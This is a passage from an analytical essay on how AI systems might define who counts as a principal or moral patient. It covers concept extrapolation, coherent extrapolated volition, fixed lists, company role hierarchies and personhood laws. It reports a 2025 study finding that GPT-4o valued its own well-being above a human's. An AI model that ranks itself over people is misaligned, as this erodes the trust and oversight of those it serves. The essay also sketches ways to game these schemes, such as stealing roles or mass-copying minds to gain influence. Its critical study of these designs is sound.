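Armstrong's later work is about what an AI should do at that moment. *Model splintering* occurs when the features someone used to define a goal break down, and *concept extrapolation* is the attempt to extend a concept to the new situation. On AXRP, Armstrong placed all such cases on a continuum, from a repainted car, which is obviously still a car, to a change in fundamental physics, after which it may be unclear how to extend the concept.

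In one toy example, an AI gets a reward for pictures of happy people, and every smiling face in its training pictures has "happy" written on it. Later the AI learns to change the writing and can produce a frowning face labelled "happy", so the expression and the writing no longer always match. The AI should notice this, form one candidate concept based on the expression and another based on the writing, and ask people which they meant.

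The slides describe a world model by its features, the environments it allows and a probability distribution *Q* over those environments. For an AI that has only met ordinary people, *Q* would give almost no probability to a mind without a genome, and the first upload would show that *Q* was wrong.

A great many definitions can fit the same examples. Suppose every example of a person has a human genome, a living body and a mind, and every example of something else has none of these. Three features, each present or absent, give eight combinations, and the examples cover two of them. A definition could count each of the other six as a person or not, so 2⁶, or 64, definitions fit the examples perfectly. With five features, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion.

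Nobody can choose from a billion rules, so Armstrong uses unlabelled data to determine which differences matter. If the training pictures all show a zero above a zero or a one above a one, the AI could classify them by any curve in either digit. Once it sees many pictures of a zero above a one, the useful candidates are the top digit and the bottom digit. Similarly, an AI that had encountered molar pregnancies, which have only a genome, and uploads, which have only a mind, would have two questions to ask about the six unsettled combinations.

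One of Armstrong's favourite examples of success is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. It shows that people can extend a moral concept well beyond what its authors intended. But many of the people who fought for this extension were women, whom the original concept had left out, and the voters of 1776 would probably have rejected it. If an AI consults only those it already accepts as members of the group it serves, it may not hear from the beings whose status is in question.

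Experiments have dealt with much simpler concepts. During training in the video game *CoinRun*, the coin is always at the far right of the level, so an agent cannot tell whether its goal is the coin or the end of the level. When researchers move the coin, agents often run past it. Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, reported in 2023 that its agent collected the displaced coin 72 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for earlier agents. In 2025 Oliver Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues described a more general method, ACE, which learns several concepts that agree on the labelled examples but confidently disagree on some unlabelled ones. ACE matched or beat earlier methods on tests in which two features always appeared together during training.

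These results improve on having the AI silently pick one feature, but it still missed 28 per cent of the coins, and that error rate would be poor if the AI had to recognise people instead. The tests were also easier than the problem they represent, because the experimenters had chosen in advance which features would no longer occur together.

### Noticing that a case is new

An AI can ask about a strange case only if it recognises the case as strange. Machine learning researchers call this recognition out-of-distribution detection, and it is difficult. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on.

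Many detectors rely instead on how uncertain a classifier is or how far an input lies from familiar examples. Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that both approaches measure the wrong thing. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the aeroplane has a feature that separates them. It may also be unsure about an ordinary animal that looks a little like both. By the same reasoning, an AI that had learned to tell people from animals by their speech might confidently class a chatbot as a person and be unsure about a person who cannot speak.

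Even a good detector would raise many false alarms, because new kinds of being are rare. Suppose one being in a million is of a new kind, and the detector flags 95 per cent of such beings and 5 per cent of ordinary people. In a population of a million, it would flag about 50,000 ordinary people and probably the one new being. Officials who had to review every case would soon start approving the AI's first guess. The designer could reduce the number of reviews by having the AI ask only when the answer would change what it did.

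### Asking a language model who counts

Large language models have already learned concepts of who counts from human writing, so researchers can ask them directly. In 2025, Monika Jotautaitė, Lucius Caviola and colleagues tested models with 1,003 items about discrimination by species, along with psychological questionnaires and writing tasks. The models reliably recognised speciesist statements but rarely condemned them. When they had to choose between saving one human and saving several animals, they chose the human more often than people did.

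The models did not seem to rely on species alone. When the researchers described a human and an animal as having equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference for the human, and when the animal was more capable, they tended to favour it. The researchers offer this interpretation tentatively. If it is right, the models had adopted the side of the argument from marginal cases that most people reject, without being told to. A designer who delegated the question to them might therefore get a ranking by intelligence instead of the ordinary opinion they expected.

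In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues inferred models' values from large numbers of forced choices. They found that GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Forced choices may exaggerate a slight preference, and they don't show that the model would act on it. Still, the finding is a reason not to let a model decide whether other AI systems qualify.

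The answers can also depend on the wording. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that most of the models they tested were biased towards answering "no" in moral dilemmas, so rephrasing a question could reverse the decision. A model with this bias might answer "no" both when asked whether an AI should protect an embryo model and when asked whether an AI may leave it unprotected. Asking each question both ways takes little effort and would expose this error even if nobody knew the right answer.

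These studies concerned people, animals and AI systems more than entities such as embryo models. Newer language models may also answer differently, so if a specification defines the group as "whatever the model thinks", replacing the model could change who is included without anyone deciding that it should.

### When the computation is wrong

People cannot read a learned concept to see whom it leaves out, as they can with a written rule. Kosoy's measure is hard to check even in principle, because no program can compute *K*(*U*) for every *U*. An AI would have to approximate it, and a critic would have no exact value to compare with the approximation. Concept extrapolation is better in this respect because it is meant to bring doubtful cases to people's attention, but it does not help when the AI confidently misclassifies a case.

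The most harmful mistake would be for Kosoy's AI to identify the wrong user, because it would then use all its abilities to pursue the wrong party's goals. A learned concept that misclassified one kind of being would do less harm, though it could still be fatal to beings of that kind.

People can also exploit each method. With Kosoy's protocol, someone could arrange to be the person at the keyboard when the AI starts up. With a learned concept, someone can try thousands of variations on a program until one is classified as fitting the concept. With concept extrapolation, whoever supplies the unlabelled examples influences which questions the AI asks, so a company that wanted uploads to remain unprotected could keep them out of the examples.

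Kosoy is pessimistic about building an AI around accepting correction, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls a not especially natural concept. The protocol does not promise that the AI will accept correction, so the mathematics must be right the first time. Armstrong's separate module is easier to replace, at least until the second AI is powerful enough to prevent it. Concept extrapolation allows correction case by case, but the people who answer the AI's question may understand a new kind of being no better than the AI does, so the AI should treat their answer as provisional.

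## Fixed lists, assigned roles and decisions left to others

A designer who cannot define "human" well enough could instead list the individuals whom the AI serves, or start with an imperfect group and let its members decide whom else to admit. AI companies usually do something simpler and give authority to whoever fills a certain role, such as the customer at the keyboard.

### Everyone alive on a certain date

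Suppose officials list everyone alive at noon on 1 January 2030, and an AI serves the people on the list from then on. Nobody can lose their place later because of an unusual genome or a lost clinic record, and adult identical twins each have an entry. The officials still need some idea of who counts as a person, but they apply it only once, and anyone they miss can complain before the deadline.

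Around 100 million pregnancies will be under way at noon, and about 250 babies are born every minute. If the list includes people only from birth, a baby born at 12.01 will never be on it, even though one born two minutes earlier is. If it includes them from an earlier stage, the officials must enter embryos before anyone can tell which will split into twins and which are molar pregnancies.

A patient in a coma is alive and so belongs on the list. Patients whose brains have died are harder to classify, because the legal definition of death varies from place to place. In December 2013, doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath brain-dead. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law lets families reject that standard on religious grounds, and she stayed legally alive there until 2018. Whether a list drawn up in 2015 included her would have depended on which state's officials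 compiled it.

Several hundred people have had their bodies or heads frozen after legal death in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Nobody will know by noon whether this practice, called cryonics, works. The officials could enter these patients provisionally, since an entry requires little while the patient is frozen.

A listed person might also divide. An embryo with one entry may become twins, and an adult may one day upload their mind and run several copies of it. The list settles who is included and how they are counted at a single moment, but it cannot track them over time, because a name does not determine which later being it refers to. The designer would need a further rule, such as one that has the successors share the entry, as copies might share a vote.

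### Whether the people on the list care enough about the rest

People born after the list is made are the largest group it leaves out. At present birth rates, they will be nearly four in ten people after thirty years, and eventually almost everyone. The fallback in the 2015 exchange was to trust the people on the list to look after those born later.

A simple model shows how much care this requires. Give each listed person a weight of 1, and suppose that parents give each child's interests a fraction *c* of the weight they give their own. A child of two listed parents gets *c* from each, or 2*c* in total. A grandchild gets *c* from each of two parents who count for 2*c*, or (2*c*)². After *n* generations, a descendant's weight is

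(2*c*)ⁿ.

If *c* is exactly one half, remote descendants count for as much as the people on the list. The tenth generation has a weight of about 0.11 if *c* is 0.4, and about 0.006 if *c* is 0.3. Many parents would say they care about their children at least as much as about themselves, so the fallback is better than it first looks.

The model depends on every child having two parents who care about the child and want for it what it wants for itself. An orphan may get nothing. A daughter whose parents think women should obey their husbands may get an AI that helps keep her obedient. A clone or a newly written digital mind gets no weight until someone cares about it, and it may have no relatives on the list. Even well-loved descendants would be protected but unable to instruct the AI, because only the people on the list could do that.

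### A motive for killing

If only the living people on a fixed list count, each death increases the survivors' influence, as in a tontine, an old investment scheme in which dead members' shares went to those still alive. The last hundred survivors would together control an AI that affected billions of people.

In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, the risk researcher Baum (2024) describes a worse possibility. One country builds a powerful AI that follows the values of everyone currently alive, while another invests in weapons. The second country then kills everyone in the first, so the AI follows the killers' values. Baum notes that governments could also influence the AI more slowly, through fertility policy or forced sterilisation. If AI systems' values also counted, their owners could copy them in bulk to gain influence.

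A date in the past removes much of this incentive, if the AI keeps giving the dead the same weight and following the wishes they had. Nobody would then gain influence by killing a listed person. But over time, the AI would increasingly follow the wishes of dead people, who can no longer change their minds.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

If the starting group can revise the rule, the designer does not have to get the list right for ever. The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces the idea with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's *volition*. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and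 had spent longer growing up together, and would act where these idealised wishes agreed.

Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them. A weak and muddled preference shared by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes turned out too chaotic to predict, the AI would call a programmer or shut down rather than guess, so that the attempt failed "visibly and safely".

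Yudkowsky's proposal would extrapolate the wishes of humanity as it exists when the AI starts. The extrapolated majority would then decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round. Yudkowsky also considered an AI that gave each individual their own wish, but someone would first have to define an individual, and that definition would be permanent. Individuals under fixed rules could not change those rules together, though a collective could later decide to let individuals go their own way.

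Yudkowsky gave infants as another reason not to extrapolate each mind separately. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult. In his account, only its genes and its parents have that aim, so an AI that enhanced an infant strictly by the infant's own wishes might produce a brilliant mind that never became humanlike. People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might also lack the complexity to want what others would call rescue. Yudkowsky would leave such cases to humanity's collective judgement, though he admits that a later civilisation might regard this as tyranny.

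The caution about infants is sensible, but it makes it unclear why they are included in the base. If an infant's wishes are too simple to extrapolate safely, including the infant adds little, and adults in effect decide for it.

CEV also creates an edge case, because the AI might have to simulate people in so much detail to predict what they would want that the simulations were themselves people. Yudkowsky discusses forbidding sentient simulations, but worries that this could distort the predictions, including predictions about which simulations count as sentient. The AI would need a partial answer to who counts before it could use CEV to find a better one.

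### Why everyone alive and nobody else

Yudkowsky later defended this base at more length on Arbital, a website for explaining AI alignment. His article there, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives three main reasons for leaving out other mammals. First, giving them a direct say might be an irreversible mistake, and if humans ought to give them one, humanity's idealised wishes will include doing so. Second, extrapolated animals might want something terrible, such as a world in which a few enhanced animals rule over others that suffer. Third, some people do not care about animals, and it seems fair for those who do to use some of their own influence to protect them.

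Arbital concedes that the first two reasons would equally justify extrapolating only the people who built the AI. The case for including all of humanity therefore depends on fairness and keeping the peace. People who had no say might resent the project or try to stop it. Animals and the dead cannot, and the living can decide to include the dead later. "People who are still alive" is supposed to be a *Schelling point*, an option people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out.

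The base includes young children, uncontacted tribes and revivable cryonics patients, even though they cannot object either. Arbital's reasons are that they will live in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might take offence if they were left out, that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, and that including them keeps the boundary simple.

Some of these reasons also apply to a young chimpanzee, which will live in that future and is also powerless. The best remaining reason to treat it differently from a human infant is that the infant has human relatives who would object to its exclusion, but this makes the infant's inclusion depend on other people's feelings.

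A commenter on the same page doubted that any base was a strong Schelling point. One person might propose equal weight for everyone alive, while another might propose equal weight for every creature an AI could extrapolate. A rich person might want weight to be proportional to present influence, a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might include future generations. The commenter argued that if the purpose is to prevent a fight over AI, each person should get enough influence to have no reason to fight. Equal weight would take influence away from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator.

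Defenders of equal weight can reply that advanced AI would make everyone rich enough not to mind. The commenter accepted this for people who only want happy, ordinary lives. But many people also care about what the rest of the world is like, and their aims compete for the same resources. This objection defeats the claim that "everyone alive" is a uniquely natural line. The line is still a workable convention, because officials can count living people but can't list the people of the year 3000.

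### Moret's case for including all sentient beings

Most of the beings an AI could make suffer are not human. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes a *sentientist* version of CEV that extrapolates the wishes of every sentient being, including animals and any digital minds. The argument starts from two proposals that almost everyone would reject, one to extrapolate only the wishes of the head of the company that builds the AI and the other to extrapolate only the wishes of men. Everyone else might still do well if those included cared enough about them on reflection, but nobody would want to rely on that if a safer option were available. Ordinary CEV leaves animals relying on humans in the same way.

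Moret thinks animals run a greater risk than women would under the men-only version. People usually care more about those who resemble them, and factory farming is evidence of how they treat animals when they have the power. Digital minds might be worse off still, because someone could easily copy a suffering program billions of times. Moret would therefore include any being with a non-negligible chance of sentience.

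New beings would join the base when they came into existence. Moret rejects an apparently similar rule, under which the AI would try to satisfy everyone who would exist *after* its action. Such an AI could score well by creating enormous numbers of easily pleased minds. Under Moret's rule, existing beings decide through their extrapolated wishes whether to create new ones, knowing that the newcomers will have a say. This restrains the AI, but a company could still fill a data centre with obedient minds the day before the AI starts.

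Moret answers several objections:

- Predators might want violent things. Their potential victims' wish to avoid agony would count heavily against them.
- Most voters would reject the proposal. Democratic theory often gives a say to everyone whom a decision affects, and animals are among those affected.
- A base of living humans is simpler. A base of one person is simpler still, and no better for it.

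The reply about predators would be strongest if the animals had only a veto. Giving them equal influence would have much larger effects, because there are so many of them.

| Group joining 8 billion humans | Rough number | Humans' share of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 250,000 | 99.997 per cent |
| Chickens | 27 billion | 23 per cent |
| Insects | 10 quintillion | Less than a billionth |

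Reducing each insect's influence to a thousandth, to reflect doubt about its sentience, would still leave insects collectively with more than a million times as much influence as humans. Moret could reply that insects want little beyond not suffering, so their wishes would rarely conflict with ours. That may be true of insects today, but the procedure extrapolates what they would want if their minds were greatly improved, and Moret agrees that nobody knows what that would be.

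Even a small group could cause trouble if the AI combined wishes badly. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to Arbital describing a problem he credited to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose members bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Ninety-nine per cent would create a world worth +1 to everyone else, but 1 per cent would create a hell worth −100. The lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to an ordinary member, which is worse than getting nothing. The 99 per cent would do better to give the hostile minority every resource in return for not creating the hell. Yudkowsky accepted that this rules out such a lottery as a starting point for bargaining. Any proposal to admit unfamiliar minds also has to avoid giving a hostile minority this kind of leverage.

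Moret is cautious about putting the proposal into practice. An AI built to care about digital minds might create many of them and then, through some small error, fail to recognise their suffering. An AI that had never valued them would be less likely to create them. Campaigning for the sentientist version could also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off.

Moret's comparison with the men-only base shows convincingly that animals should not have to rely on human goodwill, but not that they need a share of control. A designer could protect their welfare directly, for instance by forbidding the AI to cause severe suffering, and extrapolate only what humans want. But Yudkowsky refuses to write even a bill of rights into the starting rules, because he expects at least three out of ten rights to be wrong.

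### Can a starting group be trusted to admit others?

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers cannot leave this decision to the AI. To use *social choice*, which derives one decision from many individuals' views, an AI needs rules for who has *standing* (whose views count), how to find out those views and how to combine them. The process may later change who has standing, but it does so by consulting those who had it at the start, just as women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

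Switzerland is a good test of how reliably a starting group admits the people it left out, because male voters there decided the question directly. In 1959 about two-thirds of them voted against letting women vote in national elections. In 1971 about two-thirds voted in favour. In the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, men were still refusing women the vote in local affairs in 1990, until the country's highest court overruled them. The men did admit women, but this took repeated votes, decades of campaigning by the women and, in one canton, a court that did not answer to the local voters.

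Many of the men of 1959 would probably have voted differently with more knowledge and reflection, as a supporter of CEV could point out. But extrapolation corrects mistakes more reliably than it corrects selfishness, and Yudkowsky admits this. If 80 per cent of people remained selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, or to let anyone with a computer create sentient beings and torture them.

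Chimpanzees are also an unusually easy case, because admitting all of them would reduce each human's influence by only about 0.003 per cent. Admitting chickens would reduce it by more than three-quarters, so humans would have a strong reason to look for arguments against admitting them. A starting group is therefore most trustworthy when deciding whether to admit small groups, and least trustworthy when deciding about groups that could outvote it, such as mass-produced digital minds. Reluctance to admit a group that large may also be justified, so an observer would find it hard to tell whether the members were being prudent or greedy.

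Who has standing can determine who comes to exist. Baum cites a poll in which most Americans opposed several technologies for enhancing people. An AI that consulted only present humans might prevent enhanced descendants from ever being born. If those descendants had standing too, the AI would also weigh their wish to exist. Baum thinks future generations need standing from the start for a similar reason, but no one can survey them, so someone living would have to act as their proxy.

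Two safeguards might help. Yudkowsky suggests a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Arbital describes a longer check, in which the AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes and then test whether the project's contributors, also extrapolated, would accept the result. If they would not, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out those parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. If the extrapolated contributors rejected this second result too, the AI would shut down.

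The check gives a minority some power to stop a cruel majority, but all the judges come from the group whose fairness is in doubt. Those left out at the start never get a vote. An outside advocate for them, like the lawyers who represented the conjoined twin Mary, would be useful, though the advocate would also have to be human.

### Roles in AI companies' documents

Companies need a rule that works now, so they define principals by role. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude lists three kinds: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. Anthropic has the most authority. Here the name means the company acting through its official processes, so a stranger who claims in a chat to work there does not acquire that authority.

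OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) describes a similar chain of command. The model obeys developers and users unless an instruction falls into a category that calls for refusal or a safer answer. Each instruction has a level of authority, and when instructions conflict, the model follows the one with the higher level. OpenAI also sets a few hard rules, mostly prohibitions, that neither developers nor users can override.

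Software can fill some of these roles. Under Anthropic's constitution, whether a party is an operator or a user depends on its role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity it is. When one copy of Claude directs others, it acts as their operator or user. In OpenAI's system, authority depends largely on where a message comes from. Text on a web page that the model opens has no authority by default, but a program that a developer sets up to write the user's messages has the user's authority.

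Roles such as "user", "tenant" and "caller" describe positions, so their definitions need not mention biology. A clone, a chimera or an upload could rent a flat, place a call or use Claude. Hydatidiform moles and cell lines cause no difficulty because they never make requests. The Hensel sisters could share an account, and the AI would treat them as one user even when they disagreed. Assigning roles by account is harmless when an AI serves each account separately. But if a company let its users vote on a model's values, one person with 2,000 accounts would have the same advantage as one person with 2,000 uploaded copies.

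Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct depends more on the word "human". THE Journal reported in September 2026 that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires models to accept shutdown. Microsoft had not yet used it in training, and a revised version is to guide development from 2027. The phrase "human control" needs no definition today, but it would if an engineer whose mind had been uploaded ordered a shutdown while a colleague with a body ordered the model to carry on.

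Assigning roles does not settle how an AI should treat those who give it no instructions. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should consider people outside the conversation and weigh the interests of any non-human moral patients. OpenAI discusses a user who wants help harming another person. Both documents therefore face the original question again when someone could get hurt. If a user asks an AI to delete a stored upload or destroy a dish of brain organoids, knowing that the request comes from a user does not determine whether carrying it out would harm anyone.

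### Laws that say what is not a person

Some American legislatures have defined persons partly by exclusion. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, such as the right to own property or to sue. Companies have it, so it is not the same as being human. Idaho in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023 passed laws that deny it to artificial intelligence, animals and parts of the natural environment. Utah passed a law with a longer list in 2024. It bars government bodies in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, bodies of water, land, plants or nonhuman animals, among other things. The list ends with any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being.

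It is unclear how Utah's wording would apply to an upload. A court could call an upload artificial intelligence because it is software, or decide that the intelligence is not artificial because nobody designed it and every part of it came from a human brain. The computer is an inanimate object, but the mind it runs may not be. The closing words about taxonomic domains do not help, because those domains classify living organisms and an upload belongs to none of them. Utah's judges would face much the same task as the Law Lords did with cloned embryos, but the statute's purpose would help them less, because its drafters wanted to keep rights from rivers and chatbots and probably had no view about uploaded humans.

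Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, is clearer and harsher. It defines AI to include any software or machine that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, which would almost certainly cover an upload. The bill would bar such systems from legal personhood, marriage, owning property and managing companies. If an Ohio resident died while being uploaded, the heirs would inherit the estate and the upload would have no claim to it.

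The Ohio bill would also declare all AI systems nonsentient, which goes further than denying them rights. Animals are not legal persons in Utah, yet cruelty laws protect them, and a legislature could similarly protect uploads without giving them property or votes. Ohio's declaration would make this harder, because a cruelty law is difficult to apply when another law defines the victim as unable to feel. Whether something is in pain is also a question of fact, which a legislature cannot settle by vote as it can settle who may own a house.

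### Comparing the errors

Who is most likely to notice a mistake depends on the method. Adults missing from a list can complain before the deadline, but people born afterwards will have no one to complain to. A customer soon notices when an AI obeys the wrong account. With CEV, hardly anyone could check whether the AI had predicted humanity's idealised wishes correctly, because a surprising result might be either an error or the moral progress the method was meant to find.

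Assigned roles limit harm the most, at least while each AI works for one customer at a time under rules that the customer cannot override. An AI that followed CEV would influence everything at once, so leaving a group out of the extrapolation base could harm all its members indefinitely. A statute that wrongly denies personhood can also do widespread harm, but only within the state's borders.

A closed list is unusually hard to exploit by mass production, because creating embryos in a laboratory or copies in a data centre adds no entries after the cutoff date. Someone who wants more influence has to impersonate, manipulate or kill a listed person, and the designer can remove the reward for killing by letting the dead keep their weight. A role is much easier to steal, since a password may be enough. A base that includes everyone who exists when the AI starts gives people a reason to create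 as many supporters as they can beforehand.

Roles and statutes are the easiest to correct, because companies can revise their documents within weeks and legislatures can repeal laws. A list can be just as easy to correct if an outside body has the authority to amend it. CEV is meant to correct itself, but any corrections after the first round depend on whoever that round left in charge. A role with identity checks is the best of these methods for choosing who gives an AI instructions, but the worst for deciding whom the AI must not harm, because the beings in most danger often have no account.
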